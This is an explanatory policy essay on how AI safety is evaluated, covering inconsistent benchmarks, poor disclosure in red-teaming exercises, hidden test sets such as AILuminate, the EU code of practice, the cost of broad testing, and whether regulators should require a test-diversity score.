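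Ulurmak and Kurban surveyed 373 studies and found no single set of safety tests that covered several aspects of safety and that evaluators had applied consistently to the leading models. Organisations use different attackers, numbers of attempts and judges, which makes models hard to compare. A model with an attack success rate of 2% after one attempt is much less resistant than a model with the same rate after 15 attempts, but the two look identical in a summary table.

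A published benchmark may also have little influence on a developer's decisions. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Participants were often unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any model developers had adopted it.

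The participants who worked in industry relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. Those sources may well be more varied than a fixed set of prompts, but companies rarely share them, so outsiders can't check. An assessor should therefore ask which tests influenced the decision to release a model. Five interviews are too few to establish how common these experiences are, especially since Li and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and social media.

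#### Red teaming as "security theater"

Red teaming has similar problems with disclosure. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including ones by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of them, and the organisers of only one released the full set of 38,961 attacks.

The study also shows how a broad assignment can produce narrow inputs. Organisers often asked testers to look for harmful behaviour in general, hoping this would lead to varied attacks. But some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because it was easy to get harmful responses there. More difficult areas may have gone untested.

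Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They accept that red teaming can be valuable and that companies may do more than they disclose. They mainly criticize vague exercises that outsiders can't evaluate.

One proposal is a bank of questions for organisers to answer at each stage of a testing exercise. Before it starts, they should state which version of the model they are testing, which threats they have in mind, how they will judge success and what blind spots the team may have. During the exercise, they should record the testers' instructions, time, computing power and access to the model, and consider whether these match a real attacker's resources. Afterwards, they should say who can see the findings and justify anything they withhold.

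These questions would reveal a lot about who searched and under what conditions, but less about the resulting inputs, since none covers the number of attacks of each kind or the number of near-copies. An assessor could use the bank to examine how testers organised a red-team exercise, and the nine questions to examine what they tried.

### Should regulators require a diversity score?

A required diversity score would be simple to enforce, but developers could game it. They can raise many such scores by padding inputs with irrelevant text or by choosing a favourable way to measure similarity. Gaming is harder if the assessor calculates several measures that the developer didn't choose and then reads a sample of the inputs, but this requires access to the inputs and some expert judgment.

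If developers publish their test inputs, the text may end up in training data, and later models may do well on the test without being safer. A list of untested kinds of input could also show attackers where to look. These are good reasons to keep some details confidential, but developers can usually still publish the number of inputs and failures for each broad kind without revealing the attacks themselves.

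#### Hidden test sets

The industry consortium MLCommons hides part of the test set for AILuminate, a safety benchmark it released in December 2024. The set has more than 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. About half form a practice set, from which MLCommons has published a sample of 1,200. It keeps the other half secret for official tests, and reports an overall grade and a grade for each category. If the two halves are alike, a model that does much better on the practice prompts was probably trained too specifically for them.

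NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, focusing first on models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Keeping a test's inputs secret protects them from being used as training material, but it doesn't make them varied. The first version of AILuminate used only single messages, so even 12,000 hidden prompts could not reveal a failure that develops over a long conversation. Most readers also can't check hidden inputs for near-copies, so someone independent has to see them.

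The EU code offers a partial solution. Developers give the AI Office a detailed report and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out of the summary anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Signatories also agree not to train their models on the inputs that independent evaluators use to test released models without the evaluators' permission. These rules can protect a test while allowing outside scrutiny, but the public has to trust that the AI Office has enough skilled staff to examine the reports.

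#### Cost and depth

Testing a wider variety of inputs also costs more money. To show that a model's failure rate is probably below 1% in each of the 314 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024, a tester would need 299 independent passes per category, or nearly 94,000 in total. At one minute per response, a person would need almost 1,600 hours to judge them. Automated judges would be much cheaper, but people would still have to check their accuracy on different kinds of input.

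A tester who used only 20 inputs per category would need 6,280 in total. Even if the model passed them all, its failure rate in any one category could still be as high as about 14%. Yet the tester could truthfully report 100% coverage. This illustrates the most serious objection to a required score, which is that a long list of categories can reward a developer for checking everything superficially.

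In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "much broader and more ingenious stable of evaluations". Breadth is fairly easy to count, but a score based on breadth doesn't measure ingenuity. A skilled tester may find a serious weakness with one attack developed over weeks, while a program that tries one simple prompt in each of 300 categories may find nothing.

Testers can reduce the conflict between breadth and depth by starting with a small, varied trial, as long as they examine the most dangerous kinds of input closely even if the early results look good. The EU code also allows scrutiny to vary with the level of risk and lets small companies provide less detail.

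The objections apply much more strongly to a required score than to required disclosure. A regulator could ask for the number of inputs, the number of attempts and the results for each kind of input that a safety claim covers, without setting a target for diversity. Developers could then save money by testing fewer kinds, but they would have to make a narrower claim, and customers could see what it left out.
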